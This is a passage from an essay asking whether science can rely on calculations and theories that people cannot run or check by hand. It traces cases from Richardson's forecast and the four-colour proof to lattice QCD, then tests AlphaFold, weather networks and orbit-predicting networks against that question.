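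In his 1922 book, Richardson wrote that calculating his forecast by hand had taken "the best part of six weeks". Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, shows that Richardson's other figures imply about 960 hours of work, or roughly 23 hours a day for six weeks. Lynch thinks ten hours a week for two years is more likely.

Richardson calculated that the pressure at the ground would change by 145 millibars in six hours, about a seventh of its normal value. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Weather Forecasting Through the Ages*, some of the predicted changes could not happen under any known conditions on Earth. Yet the arithmetic was correct, as Lynch explains in *Richardson's Forecast* (2004). Pressure at the ground is the weight of the air above, so it rises when more air flows into a column than out of it. The two flows are large and nearly cancel, so a small error in the wind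 causes a large error in the difference. Lynch gives the example of a box of air 15 km across. If air enters one side just 1 metre per second faster than it leaves the other, the pressure rises by about 7 pascals a second, enough to double it in four hours. In the real atmosphere, the rising pressure soon pushes the air back out, so the pressure swings up and down. Richardson had found the rate of change at one instant of such a swing and multiplied it by six hours.

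Meteorologists later fixed this by smoothing the starting data, taking much shorter time steps, or simplifying the equations so that they don't produce the swings. Richardson had already suggested five ways of smoothing. Because he had published his working, others could establish that the data and the long time step caused the problem, and that the equations were sound.

Richardson estimated that 64,000 people would have to calculate together to keep pace with the weather over the whole globe. Lynch puts the number at 204,800, because Richardson seems to have counted the atmospheric columns for only one hemisphere, and at more than a million for the forecast to arrive early enough to be useful.

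Nobody hired the people needed to compute weather forecasts by hand. In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann published the first computer forecast, which used a drastically simplified equation, and routine numerical forecasting began in the United States in 1955. So people never relied on numerical weather forecasts that they could have produced by hand, though they could calculate two columns of the atmosphere for one time step. That is enough for the objection if people only needed to be able to derive simple cases, but not if they needed to be able to derive the predictions they used.

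### The Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou experiment

In the early 1950s physicists at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, had a new computer called the MANIAC and were looking for problems that people could not solve by hand, as Grant recounts in *We thank Miss Mary Tsingou* (2020). Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam settled on a vibrating string, and Mary Tsingou wrote the program. Fermi, Pasta and Ulam (1955), in *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I*, treat the string as a row of up to 64 points joined by springs. If xᵢ is the distance of the ith point from its resting place, its acceleration is

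(xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ) + α((xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² − (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)²)

The first part is the force from ordinary springs, which pull in proportion to how far they are stretched. The part multiplied by α is at most about a tenth as large and makes the force slightly out of proportion to the stretch.

With ordinary springs, a string that starts in a single smooth arch keeps vibrating in that pattern forever, as a student can prove on paper. Irregular springs let energy leak into other patterns, like the harmonics of a violin string. The physicists expected the energy to spread evenly over all the patterns and wanted to know how long this would take. Instead, the energy moved among the first few patterns, and eventually 97 per cent of it returned to the pattern it had started in, according to American Scientist (2009).

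In one run the computer followed 32 points through about 30,000 time steps, which makes 960,000 updates. At a minute each on a desk calculator, that is 16,000 hours, or eight years' work for one person. Delaunay spent longer than that calculating the Moon's motion by hand. Los Alamos employed young women to do this sort of arithmetic, and Tsingou had been one of them, so a roomful could have finished within a year. The calculation was therefore possible by hand, but a laboratory probably wouldn't have paid for it when everybody thought they knew the answer.

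The result was so surprising that an error in the program was an obvious possibility. Fermi and colleagues confirmed that the total energy stayed constant, as it should. They also ran the program with ordinary springs, for which they knew the answer, and its results were still right to within about 1 per cent after 10,000 steps or more. Somebody could also explain every instruction in the code. Tsingou recalled that the three physicists knew nothing about programming, although *1953* (2023) cites Ulam's testimony that Fermi learned very quickly and worked on the flowcharts.

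Some critics suspected that the run had been too short. In 1972 Tsingou, by then Mary Menzel, and the physicist James Tuck ran the problem for much longer and found that the energy kept returning. Students can write the program in 15 lines of code, according to *Pioneer Women in Chaos Theory* (2009), so anyone who doubts the result can rewrite the program and check.

In the 1960s, Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal offered an explanation. They treated the row of points as a continuous line, which led them to an equation that two Dutch physicists had published in 1895 for waves in canals. The equation allows solitary waves that keep their shape, and in Zabusky and Kruskal's computer runs these waves moved apart and later came back together almost exactly as they had begun. For several years before that, physicists could reproduce the result but not explain it. This fits the precedent argument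 fairly well, except that the result followed from Newton's laws of motion, which physicists did understand.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed, while colouring a map of the English counties, that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. Nobody proved that four are enough for every map until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did so with a computer. The theorem is pure mathematics and makes no predictions about nature, but its proof started a long argument over whether people may rely on a calculation that nobody can read.

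The proof of the four-colour theorem supposes that some maps need five colours, takes the smallest of them and shows that it cannot exist. The easy cases take a few lines. If the smallest map contains a country with only three neighbours, shrinking that country away leaves a smaller map that four colours are enough for. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, so the fourth is free, and the map did not need five colours after all. A country with four neighbours also requires swapping two colours along a chain of countries. Every map contains a country with five neighbours or fewer, so only the case of five remained. Alfred Kempe published an argument for that case too in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake 11 years later.

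Appel and Haken used a list of more than 1,400 larger arrangements of countries in place of the country with five neighbours. They showed, largely by hand, that the smallest map must contain at least one arrangement on the list, and used the computer to show that it cannot contain any. In the simplest kind of check, the program goes through every colouring of the ring of countries around an arrangement and looks for colour swaps that let the middle be coloured too. The largest rings had 14 countries and could each be coloured in 199,291 ways, not counting colourings that differ only in the names of the colours. The work took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

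In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Proofs had been surveyable, meaning short and clear enough for a person to check as a whole, but nobody had gone through the computer's part of this one. People believe that part because computers are generally reliable and this one produced the required result, which is the kind of reason they have for believing an experiment. Tymoczko did not reject the theorem, but he thought that accepting it meant letting experiment into mathematics.

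Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that hand calculation also rests on trust. Someone who adds up a long column of figures has to assume that they followed the rules and copied the result correctly, and we can doubt these facts about a person just as we can doubt facts about a machine. Tyler Burge later compared reliance on a computer with ordinary reliance on memory and on what other people tell us. Secco and Pereira (2017) connect the dispute with Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and argue that this distinction dissolves some of the dispute's supposed problems.

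The record of mistakes supports the reply. Kempe's and Delaunay's mistakes were human errors. A mailing-list post, *Question about theoretical physics*, reports at second hand that somebody who tried to verify all of Appel and Haken's proof found many small errors in its diagrams and never finished. In the 1990s Robin Thomas and three colleagues decided it would be easier to prove the theorem again using the same approach than to check the old proof. Their version needs only 633 arrangements. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) gives another proof, with 2,822 arrangements, all of which pass the simplest kind of check.

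Still, Tymoczko was right that the four-colour proof is different. A sceptic can redo any single step, or the whole check for a small ring, but not the entire proof. People who trusted Delaunay's calculation, by contrast, were trusting someone who had worked through every term.

In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in the proof assistant Coq, software that checks every step of a proof. His version covers both the programs and the reasoning that connects them. Gonthier had to spell out points that mathematicians had treated as obvious, such as how to describe a map without appealing to a picture, and this required some new mathematics. Someone who doubts the theorem no longer has to trust programs written specially for it, only the translation of the theorem into Coq's language and the small part of Coq that does the final checking. This removed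 most of the worry about mistakes. But nobody can survey Gonthier's proof either, so if Tymoczko was right that a proof has to be surveyable, the theorem still lacks one. The check also didn't show why four colours are enough. Even after proving the theorem again, Thomas had described the result in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* as "not yet fully understood".

### The mass of the proton

The calculation of the proton's mass is the clearest counterexample to the claim about every historical case. Protons and neutrons consist of quarks, held together by particles called gluons. The theory that describes this, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), dates from the early 1970s, and its basic equation fits on one line. The quarks' own masses make up only a few per cent of the proton's. The rest should come from the energy of the quarks and gluons, through E = mc², but for some 35 years nobody could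 calculate it with all the errors under control.

People could derive other consequences of QCD by hand. In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer showed that the force between quarks weakens at very short distances, so physicists can treat quarks there as nearly free and add small corrections, much as Clairaut did for the Moon. In 1974 Kenneth Wilson put the theory on a grid of points in space and time, where one can show with pencil and paper that quarks cannot escape from one another when the force is very strong. Neither method works for the proton, which lies between these extremes.

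On the grid, the program calculates the proton's mass from an average over all possible arrangements of the gluon field, each weighted as the theory specifies. Fodor, in *The Origin of Mass of the visible Universe*, describes this as an integral in a billion dimensions. No computer can go through every arrangement, so the program generates a random sample in which the more likely ones appear more often. It then measures how fast a signal with the proton's properties fades from one time step to the next, because the signal fades faster for a heavier particle.

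*Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses* (Dürr, Fodor and colleagues, 2009), first published in *Science* in 2008, reports a calculation on grids of points in space and time. The largest grid had 48 points in each direction of space and 64 in time, or about 7 million in total. Writing down one arrangement of the gluon field on it takes about 510 million numbers. At one number a second, day and night, that would take 16 years, before any calculation starts. The program generated hundreds or thousands of arrangements at each of 14 settings, though most of the grids were smaller. *Proton and neutron masses calculated from first principles* (Johnston, 2008) reports that the team used two supercomputers and two computing clusters.

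The team used three measured particle masses to fix the theory's three adjustable numbers, then calculated nine others. The calculation does not distinguish protons from neutrons, and it gave their mass as 936 MeV, with a statistical error of 25 and a systematic error of 22. The measured value is 939 MeV.

Nobody could check this by hand, so the team repeated the calculation on finer grids to see whether the answer changed. The grid spacings were about 0.125, 0.085 and 0.065 femtometres (a proton is a little under 2 femtometres across). The error due to the grid should shrink with the square of the spacing, so it should be 3.7 times smaller on the finest grid than on the coarsest. The masses hardly changed, so the error was already small. The team then extrapolated to a spacing of zero.

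Everyone knew the right answer in advance, which is a more awkward problem, because a team can easily keep adjusting its analysis until it gets the expected number. Dürr and colleagues tried to prevent this by running every combination of the reasonable choices. They had two ways to set the scale, two ways to extrapolate to the real quark masses, three ranges of data, two ways to extrapolate to zero spacing and 18 time intervals for reading off the signal. That made 432 analyses for each particle, and they reported the median result.

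Other groups had written their own programs. Kronfeld (2008), in *The Weight of the World Is Quantum Chromodynamics*, mentions a separate calculation announced a few months earlier by a Japanese collaboration, using quark masses closer to the real ones. Fodor lists several more groups but says that each had neglected something. *Light Hadron Masses from Lattice QCD* (2012) reviews several ways to put QCD on a grid. Separate programs that use different grid methods are unlikely to share a coding mistake, though they could all be wrong about the physics.

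Earlier results had been off by about 10 per cent for typical particles. For 20 years most calculations had left out the pairs of quarks and antiquarks that keep appearing and vanishing inside a proton, because including them took too much computing power. Like Clairaut with the comet, physicists knew what they had left out and suspected that it caused the discrepancy.

### Frigg and Reiss against Humphreys

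Philosophers disagree about how much of this was new. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, argue that computer simulations raise "few if any new philosophical problems". Scientists have always studied stand-ins, such as mice in place of patients, and they made simplifications that contradict their theories long before they had computers. Frigg and Reiss also discuss a pendulum with a hinge partway along its arm. People can solve the equation exactly when the hinge is locked, but they need a computer to follow the motion when it is free. The symbols stand for the same angle, position and momentum either way, so losing the exact solution doesn't change what the model means.

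Frigg and Reiss concede that simulation raises one new problem for models. If a model that people can solve exactly disagrees with the data, its assumptions are wrong, unless someone made a mistake in the algebra. If a simulation disagrees, the fault may be in the assumptions or in the method of calculation. Even if it agrees, two errors may have cancelled, which makes it riskier to use the simulation for new cases. The problem seems to be older than computers, though, because it arises whenever people have to approximate. Clairaut faced it when he calculated the motion of the Moon's apogee by hand.

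Humphreys replies that Frigg and Reiss overlook what happens between the model and its output. People may know exactly what a theory's symbols mean and still be unable to get any results from it. Frigg and Reiss think that if a mathematician found an exact solution for the hinged pendulum, the model would relate to the world just as before. Humphreys disagrees, because people could then follow the steps from the model to the prediction, which they could not do earlier. He also points to simulations of many interacting individuals, in which large-scale patterns appear only when somebody runs the program. But he notes that two of these, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation and John Conway's Game of Life, were first done by hand.

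Frigg and Reiss are right that a theory keeps its interpretation when a computer does the calculations, but Humphreys is also right that people may no longer be able to follow the derivation. People understand the equations behind a computer weather forecast but cannot do the arithmetic by hand, which is the reverse of their position with Bohr's model of the atom.

### The narrower claim

Science has managed with formalisms that nobody could interpret and with calculations that nobody could follow, but these precedents together don't show that it can manage with both problems at once. In each case, one ability helped make up for the lack of the other. Physicists could test Bohr's unexplained assumptions by calculating what followed from them. Forecasters could tell what had gone wrong with Richardson's method because they understood the equations.

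The proton is a better precedent for the defender than either. Scientists rely on a calculation of its mass that nobody could do by hand. The calculation uses QCD, a quantum theory, and physicists still disagree about what quantum theory means. But they know which number in the equation is the mass of the strange quark, and they derived by hand how the strong force changes with distance. High-energy experiments had confirmed such hand-derived consequences long before anyone could calculate the proton's mass, and that was much of the reason physicists trusted QCD.

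The universal claim therefore has to go. A narrower one fits all the cases so far:

*For each theory that science relied on before machine learning, people wrote the theory and could derive some of its consequences by hand.*

A few well-known cases cannot prove this for the whole of science. It also matters which consequences people could derive. Richardson's two columns were a fair sample because they obey the same equations as the rest of the atmosphere, but the string with ordinary springs was a poor one, since it leaves out the term that produced the surprise. Human authorship of the theory matters mainly because it guarantees that people can read it.

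Physicists trust the proton's calculated mass, which nobody derived by hand, because the answer settled as the grid used in the calculation became finer and because other programs gave similar results. Such tests may not be enough for a machine-only theory, because both depend on an equation that is separate from the program. A finer grid brings the answer closer to what the equation implies, and two teams can write different programs from the same equation. A neural network trained on data usually has no such equation. A second team can train another network on the same data, but the two may agree because both picked up the same error from the data.

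## Which AI results can only machines run, check or apply?

Nobody could run a large neural network by hand, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the networks that now help forecast the weather. But people can check the predictions of both against measurements. People find it harder to apply these networks to new kinds of cases, because they have mostly had to find out by trial where the networks fail.

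### How a network makes a prediction

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the past positions of a planet. Each unit in its first layer multiplies the numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. If the inputs are 2 and 3, a unit with weights 0.5 and 1 passes on 4, while a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 gets a sum of −2 and passes on 0. The next layer does the same to the first layer's outputs, and so on until the last layer gives the prediction.

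The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's predictions with known answers and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. People choose the arrangement of the layers, the training data and the measure of error, but the program sets the weights.

Balmer's constant R also came from fitting data, but it was one number in a rule that Balmer had written down. A single weight in a large network seldom has a function that anyone can describe. If researchers train the same network again from a different random start, they usually get quite different weights but nearly the same predictions, so it would be odd to call either set a law of nature.

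### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but finding it by experiment is slow and expensive. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, the main public archive held about 170,000 shapes in 2020. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predicted shapes. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* describes the latest version of AlphaFold, which also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and possible drugs.

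The main test of such programs is a competition called CASP, which has run every two years since 1994. Competitors receive the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have not yet made public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. Unlike physicists calculating the proton's mass, the competitors don't know the right answer in advance.

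One CASP score measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a predicted protein chain follows the real one. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the median of the best scores for single proteins passed 90 in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 first competed, and has hardly risen since. They think most of the remaining difference between the predicted and experimental structures comes from uncertainty in the experiments. In 2024 one assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures.

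The structures of other molecules were harder to predict. For complexes of several proteins, predictions averaged about 0.8 out of 1 for getting the contacts right, and antibodies bound to their targets were especially difficult. Almost every RNA prediction was poor unless somebody had already found the structure of a related molecule. Randolph adds in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that researchers still struggle to predict the structures of proteins that switch between several shapes.

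CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) therefore concentrated on the areas where these methods had done badly. Mao and Yang report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026) that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including antibody complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines and picks the best of the candidate structures. We can't tell from a ranking how accurate the winning predictions were.

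People with a laboratory can check AlphaFold's predictions one protein at a time. They cannot check all of them, since the archive of experimental structures in 2020 was less than a thousandth the size of today's database of predictions. Nor can people run AlphaFold by hand. AlphaFold 3 keeps 128 numbers for each pair of amino acids in a protein, which makes 11.5 million for a chain of 300. Copying them out once, at one number a second, would take 133 days, and the program normally revises them in ten rounds.

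### What people know about how AlphaFold works

AlphaFold's engineers had no general principle for deriving a protein's shape from its sequence, because nobody has found one, but they designed it to use evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to match, so the two positions tend to change together across related species. AlphaFold can detect these pairs because its input includes an alignment, a table of related sequences lined up position by position.

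In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) ran AlphaFold 3 on 400 proteins with and without the alignments. They measured accuracy with the TM-score, where 1 is a perfect match and anything above about 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right. The average score was 0.94 with the alignments and 0.54 without them.

Feldman and Skolnick also used simple linear formulas to try to recover facts about the protein from the numbers inside AlphaFold 3. For the distance between two amino acids, the formulas explained about 31 per cent of the variation at an early stage of the calculation and 47 per cent at the end. AlphaFold 3 therefore builds up information about distances as it goes, and some of it is in a form that people can read. The rest may be present in a form that a linear formula cannot extract. They conclude that the program works rather like an advanced fold-recognition system, which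 matches a new sequence to a known protein fold. It is useful to know what AlphaFold relies on, but this isn't a principle of protein folding.

### Altering the binding sites

People know some physics that holds for every protein, such as that two atoms cannot occupy the same space and that like charges repel. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, used this knowledge to test AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

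Masters and colleagues began with CDK2, an enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help to hold it in a pocket of the enzyme. All four programs placed ATP more or less correctly, and AlphaFold 3 was within 0.2 ångströms, a fraction of the width of an atom. The researchers then replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. In one test they used only glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that holds ATP in place. In another they used only phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. In the third they replaced each amino acid with one as unlike it as possible in size and polarity.

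With glycine, all four programs left ATP where it was. With phenylalanine, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it somewhat, while the other two kept it entirely inside the pocket. Even the third change did not dislodge ATP from its original site. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

Expecting ATP to leave is itself a prediction, so Masters and colleagues checked it with a conventional simulation of the forces between atoms. The simulation gave these probabilities of finding ATP in the pocket:

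| Pocket | Probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 |
| All glycine | 0.42 |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Opposite properties | 0.00 |

The glycine test is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP might really stay there some of the time. The other two tests are much stronger evidence.

The programs might have memorised CDK2 with ATP, which was in their training data. But three of the four did the same with a second enzyme, bound to a drug-like molecule, that was not in the training data. Masters and colleagues then applied the three changes to a standard set of 285 complexes, using only AlphaFold 3. Among the molecules it had originally placed correctly, more than half stayed in the same place whichever change was made.

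The programs took some account of chemistry. When the researchers added methyl groups to glucose one by one, which stops it from bonding to its enzyme, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the pocket, but in the simulation, glucose was almost entirely unbound after two additions. When they replaced ATP's negative groups with three positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 shifted the molecule only partly, although the pocket should have repelled it.

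Masters and colleagues suggest that the program makes nearly the same prediction because changing 11 amino acids out of several hundred hardly affects the search for related sequences, so the alignment it receives is nearly the same as before.

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) went further by altering up to 70 per cent of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing substitutions likely to ruin the structure. With 40 per cent altered, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. With 20 per cent altered, its average confidence score was 0.62, still above the 0.6 commonly treated as high. The researchers mainly compared the new predictions with AlphaFold's own earlier ones, which doesn't prove that any particular new prediction was wrong. But AlphaFold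 3 also mostly missed the change in 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch to a different fold after certain mutations.

All this concerns unusual proteins, and AlphaFold 3 is very good on ordinary ones. Given the location of the pocket, it correctly placed 93 per cent of the molecules in one benchmark, compared with about 60 per cent for a traditional physics-based program. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* mentions a concern that such benchmarks overlap with the training data. It is also hard to know which cases count as ordinary. Bohr could adapt his formula from hydrogen to helium by doubling one quantity, the charge of the nucleus. A chemist can change the charges in AlphaFold's input, but no symbol in the weights corresponds to charge, and the prediction may stay the same.

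### Weather forecasts without the equations

Weather models descended from Richardson's method solve the equations for moving air on a grid, but the newer neural networks don't use those equations. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses each prediction as input for the next, up to ten days ahead. It learned from about four decades of past weather. A ten-day forecast takes less than a minute on one specialised chip, and GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

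The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces that physics-based forecast, put its own network into routine use alongside the older model in February 2025. At the launch, the Centre reported that the network was up to 20 per cent better on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks.

Weather forecasts are easier to check than predictions about proteins, since anyone with a thermometer and a barometer can check part of a forecast within days. The networks also depend on the older physics, because a physics-based model fills the gaps between observations in their record of past weather, and a similar process produces their starting conditions.

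But a forecaster needs to know before a storm arrives whether the network can handle it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with FourCastNet, one of the earlier weather networks, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same record without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest. Then they had both versions forecast category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The second version forecast them to be much weaker than they were.

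The two versions predicted the weather in general about equally well, so an overall accuracy score would not have revealed the failure on strong storms. Two further versions were trained without strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These had some success predicting strong storms in that basin, so FourCastNet could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

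A physics-based model also makes errors with such storms, because its grid blurs the small, intense core, but its equations still hold when the wind exceeds anything on record. Weather networks do learn some physics. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested a network called Pangu-Weather on artificial situations, such as a patch of steady heating in the tropics. The simulated atmosphere responded much as textbook theory predicts, and they could recognise this as the right response only because meteorologists already had that theory.

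### Planets and the wrong laws of gravity

Proteins have no short formula to compare with the network, and the equations for weather are hard to solve. Planetary orbits are simpler, since by Newton's law the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn anything like this law.

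Researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded each as a sequence of positions at regular intervals. A network with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions in systems it had not seen.

Next they trained the network a little more on a new task, predicting forces. For our solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems, took its predictions for five separate samples, and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted each sample.

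The search produced five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out both the distance and the second mass. Three of the five did not contain the distance. When Vafa and colleagues trained a comparison model directly on the masses, positions and velocities, the search program recovered Newton's law every time, so the program did not cause the errors.

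The formulas summarise the network's estimates of forces, which it had barely been trained to make, and they may have little to do with how it predicts positions. They therefore don't show that the network had been predicting orbits with a crazy law of gravity. It is still important that the network could predict the orbits and was no closer to the force. Someone who has predicted orbits with Newton's law already has the force, because working it out is a step in the calculation.

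*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned this arrangement. A network that represents positions poorly can't work out distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

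They then trained smaller networks on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions each received. When a network received only two, they could recover the force from its internal numbers with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. Two positions a short time apart give a planet's location and velocity, which is all that Newton's mechanics requires. When a network received 100, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but they could recover the size and shape of the planet's ellipse at 0.998. They could also recover the vector along the ellipse's long axis, the same one that Pauli used for hydrogen. This network was apparently fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve, as Kepler might have done.

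The ellipse-fitting network made better predictions because using many points averages out the noise. So we can't tell from accuracy alone which method a network is using, and the more accurate network may be further from the underlying law. But people know both methods well, and the networks were opaque because people didn't know where to look.

In Liu and colleagues' data, every planet orbits the same fixed sun, so the force per unit of mass depends only on the planet's position. Finding that relationship is much easier than finding how the force varies with both masses. They also say they could find force and ellipses in the network only because they knew to look for them.

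In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) supplied some of the physics more directly. They also trained their network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved the orbits it generated, even though the extra output isn't used to generate them. They warn, however, that a network can get better at outputting a physical quantity without getting better at long forecasts.

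### The double pendulum

The AI result that sounds most like an alien theory is from 2022 and concerns the double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists describe its state with four numbers: the angles of the two arms and how fast each is turning. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues trained a neural network on videos of a double pendulum without giving it any information about angles or speeds.

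The network compressed each pair of video frames into a short list of numbers and used the list to predict the following frames. Chen and colleagues estimated that the list needed about 4.7 numbers, reasonably close to the correct four, and then trained a network limited to exactly four. Two of its variables corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. They compared the other two with speeds, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. When they retrained the network from a new starting point, it produced different variables.

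The network's unidentified variables are probably unfamiliar coordinates for a mechanics that physicists already had, and a student can derive the equations of a double pendulum on paper. The sum and difference of the pendulum's two angles carry the same information as the angles themselves, and more complicated combinations would work equally well. Nothing steered the network toward the combinations that people have names for. The method would be more troubling for something like a flickering fire, which Chen and colleagues also filmed, because nobody knows what the right variables are.

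Christou and colleagues also trained networks on images of pendulums, including a double one, but they supplied the angles and speeds as labels and built in the known formula for kinetic energy. Because people chose these variables, their meaning is already known. Given two images, the network had to predict the next 20 seconds. For a simple pendulum, the typical error in the angle was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for a network without the built-in mechanics. Predictions for the double pendulum improved too, though the team trained each version of that network only once in the original comparison.

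### Can people translate what a network represents?

Humphreys later argued that some of these representations may be untranslatable. As *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* explains the view, scientists normally keep control of a computational tool by translating its workings into the terms of their field. In a traditional model, most symbols stand for a single thing, such as a mass or a rate. In a deep network, one feature of the world may be represented across many units, and each unit may help represent many features. Humphreys thought such representations could capture aspects of nature "to which humans are not accustomed, and perhaps not even able to interpret". In his view, machines would then have their own point of view on a subject, and people would no longer be at the centre of science.

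Emanuele Ratti, the philosopher who wrote *Epistemic Control*, thinks this goes too far. He argues that scientists control a method to the extent that it can be held to the standards of their field and some of them can trace how it reaches its results. Opacity reduces this control only for some purposes. In cancer research, a network with thousands of inputs does little to explain how a tumour develops, because nobody can match its parts to genes and processes. But when researchers use the network to sort tumours into types, they can check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements, so it doesn't matter much what the internal numbers mean.

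Ratti also points out that the internal numbers are only part of the system. People decide what problem to work on, which data are good enough, and what counts as success. They decide, for example, whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm, and the network's design reflects their answer. But Ratti concedes that the tools influence people too. Biologists who adopt them may drift from explaining diseases towards classifying diseases, because the tools are good at classifying.

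The evidence on AlphaFold partly supports both Ratti and Humphreys. Masters and colleagues could suggest why the programs ignored an altered pocket because people had chosen alignments as the input, and the researchers knew what an alignment would and wouldn't show. That is the kind of control Ratti has in mind. But nobody could have found the failure by inspecting the weights, and choosing a network's training data doesn't tell anyone how it will behave on other data. Ratti's reply works better for building and checking a network than for applying it to something new. As for Humphreys, none of the four cases shows a representation that people cannot understand. Some show representations that people have not yet understood, probably for ordinary reasons in the orbit and pendulum cases.

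### Theories or only predictors?

A trained network barely fits the definition of a formalism. It has numbers and rules for combining them to produce predictions. But Newton's law worked for the Moon, the comet and the tides, whereas Vafa and colleagues' network could not infer the forces behind orbits, and AlphaFold 3 often fails to adjust its prediction when someone alters the binding pocket. "Predictor" is a better word for both of these networks and for the weather networks.

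That makes Mayer's fitted lunar tables a closer precedent for these AI results than Bohr's model of the atom. Sailors had good reason to use them, but the tables applied only to the Moon.

The distinction is one of degree, though, because a network could contain a theory that no one has written down. Feldman and Skolnick found that AlphaFold 3's internal numbers were about as informative for proteins unlike any in its training data as for familiar ones, so it has learned something fairly general. Liu and colleagues' short-sighted network computed something very close to a force.

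Many theories are already machine-only in the sense that people cannot run them. None of these four is machine-only in the strict sense, meaning that people can't run, check or apply it. Such a theory would also be hard to build about the natural world, because people can usually measure what a theory predicts. There could be exceptions, such as a prediction about an outcome a century away or a measurement that needs a neural network to interpret it. Mathematics may be a more likely source, because software has already confirmed proofs that people can hardly read.

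| System | Can people run it? | Can people check it? | Can people apply it to new cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | No | Yes, in a laboratory, for a small fraction of its predictions | Partly; they know it depends on related sequences, but its confidence scores can mislead |
| Weather networks | No | Yes, within days | Partly; strong storms missing from the training data caught one out |
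| Orbit network of Vafa and colleagues | No, but they can calculate the orbits with Newton's law | Yes | Not reliably; it failed on forces |
| Double-pendulum network of Chen and colleagues | No, but they can derive the equations of motion | Yes, against the video | Hardly; two of its four variables have no known meaning |

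## Does it matter that a person could in principle run the program by hand?

A person could in principle run AlphaFold by hand, because the program is a long list of simple steps, though nobody has time to carry them all out. A defender of the precedent argument can conclude that no theory is machine-only, and that a neural network differs from Bohr's formula only in length. That conclusion assumes that being able to carry out the steps is enough, but a person can carry out every step of a calculation and learn nothing from it except the answer.

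### Turing's clerk

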